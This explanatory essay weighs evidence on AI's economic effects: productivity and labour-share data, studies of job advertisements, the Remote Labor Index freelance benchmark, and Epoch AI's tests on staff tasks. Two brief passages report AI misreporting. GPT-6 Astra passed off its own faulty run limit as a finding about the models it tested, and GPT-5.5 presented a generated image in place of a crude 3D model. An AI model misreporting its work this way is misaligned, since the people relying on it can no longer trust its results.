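Productivity, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures as output per hour worked, has grown well, though not beyond its historical range. Productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures vary widely, and the rise over the whole year was 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. An earlier figure for the same twelve months, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower, and that revision is half as large as the smallest effect in the table.

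The share of the 2.4% productivity growth to credit to AI depends on what growth would have been without it. Measured against the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5%, there are 0.9 points to explain, but measured against the average since 1947, there are only 0.2. Growth was also faster than 1.5% over the whole period since late 2019, much of which came before ChatGPT.

Workers received 52.7% of output as pay in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but it had been falling since about 2000, long before AI could have caused the decline.

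GDP leaves out some of the benefits of AI, including the $172 billion a year that Stanford HAI estimates Americans gain from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. GDP can also rise before AI has done any useful work, because building a data centre adds to output straight away. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, so an economic boom might show only that investors expect AGI.

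Job advertisements provide some of the best evidence of an effect on employment. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combined 34.8 million advertisements from American public companies with records of about 2% of the world's AI use. It treated a company as more exposed to AI agents if its share price moved more closely with the weekly use of agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The difference was mostly in advertisements for junior jobs, with no statistically significant change for senior ones.

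These results compare companies with one another, so they don't show how much total employment fell. Less exposed companies may have hired some of the people that more exposed companies didn't. Share prices also respond to many things besides AI, though Tsyvinski checked the exposure measure against what companies said about AI in their financial filings.

A separate project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), tracks employment by workers' age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI, in partnership with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. In 2025, economists at the lab used ADP's records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. This fits with a fall in junior hiring, but the two findings are not conclusive, because technology companies had overhired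 during the pandemic and higher interest rates also gave them a reason to cut back.

Layoffs are a less reliable sign. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers normally lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month, so these cuts were about 1% of a normal six-month total. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

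### Paid projects that agents can finish

If AI has little visible effect on the economy, firms may be slow to use capable systems, or the systems may not yet be able to do the jobs. To tell these apart, researchers can give AI real paid work and see whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects include architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200. The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client.

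Three human evaluators compare each AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. With so few projects, chance could move the highest score by about five points in either direction. The leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or later models.

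Some of the rise came from a better test setup. The first agents could spend $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. A second agent also criticised Fable 5's work until it improved or the money ran out. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, because five out of six attempts would fail. The average freelancer's fee was $633. Actual costs were lower because many attempts stopped before the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the failures.

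Finding flaws in the models' work takes skill. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. Longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones, so METR's time horizons would be a poor guide to this kind of work.

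Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work help explain why better models have had a limited economic effect. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

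If AI's work on a five-hour task takes four hours to check and repair, it saves one hour. Once the work is good enough to use without checking, it saves all five. The economic effect can therefore stay small as models improve, then grow quickly. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered also lowers the average score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of newer models, none of which met the standard for an employee.

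Even a perfect score on the freelance projects would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that each task is clearly defined and largely self-contained, whereas much of a real job is working out what the client needs. Demand can also shift to new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

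These tests are better evidence that AGI has not arrived than the productivity figures. They measure what the systems can do when somebody tries to use them, so slow adoption can't explain the failures. But the tests don't cover systems that companies haven't released.

### How strongly a quiet economy counts against AGI

The formula from the first section shows how much an ordinary economy should lower someone's estimate of the probability that AGI exists. In it, *m* is the chance that the economy would still look ordinary if AGI existed. Suppose someone puts the probability at 10% before looking at the statistics. If the system could do only desk work and had gone on sale a year ago, *m* might be 80%, and an ordinary economy would lower the probability only to about 8%. If the system were cheap, could also do physical work and had been on sale for ten years, *m* might be 5%, and the probability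 would fall to about 0.6%. These values of *m* are guesses, but they show why an ordinary economy is strong evidence against an old, cheap and fully general AGI and weak evidence against a new one that can do only desk work.

A booming economy would not prove that AGI had arrived. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 70% that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But their answers about AGI implied about a 20% chance that the panel would recognise it by 2039. Many apparently expect AI to transform the economy before they would call it AGI.

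If a general system did go on sale, tests such as the Remote Labor Index could show it within weeks, because their results don't depend on firms reorganising. The seller's revenue would probably rise next. Job advertisements would change before employment did, since a firm can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss people, and changes in national productivity might take years to stand out from ordinary variation. Cheap agents that handle routine tasks could explain a fall in junior hiring, but a system that could do nearly all desk work should also reduce advertisements for senior staff, where Tsyvinski found no significant change.
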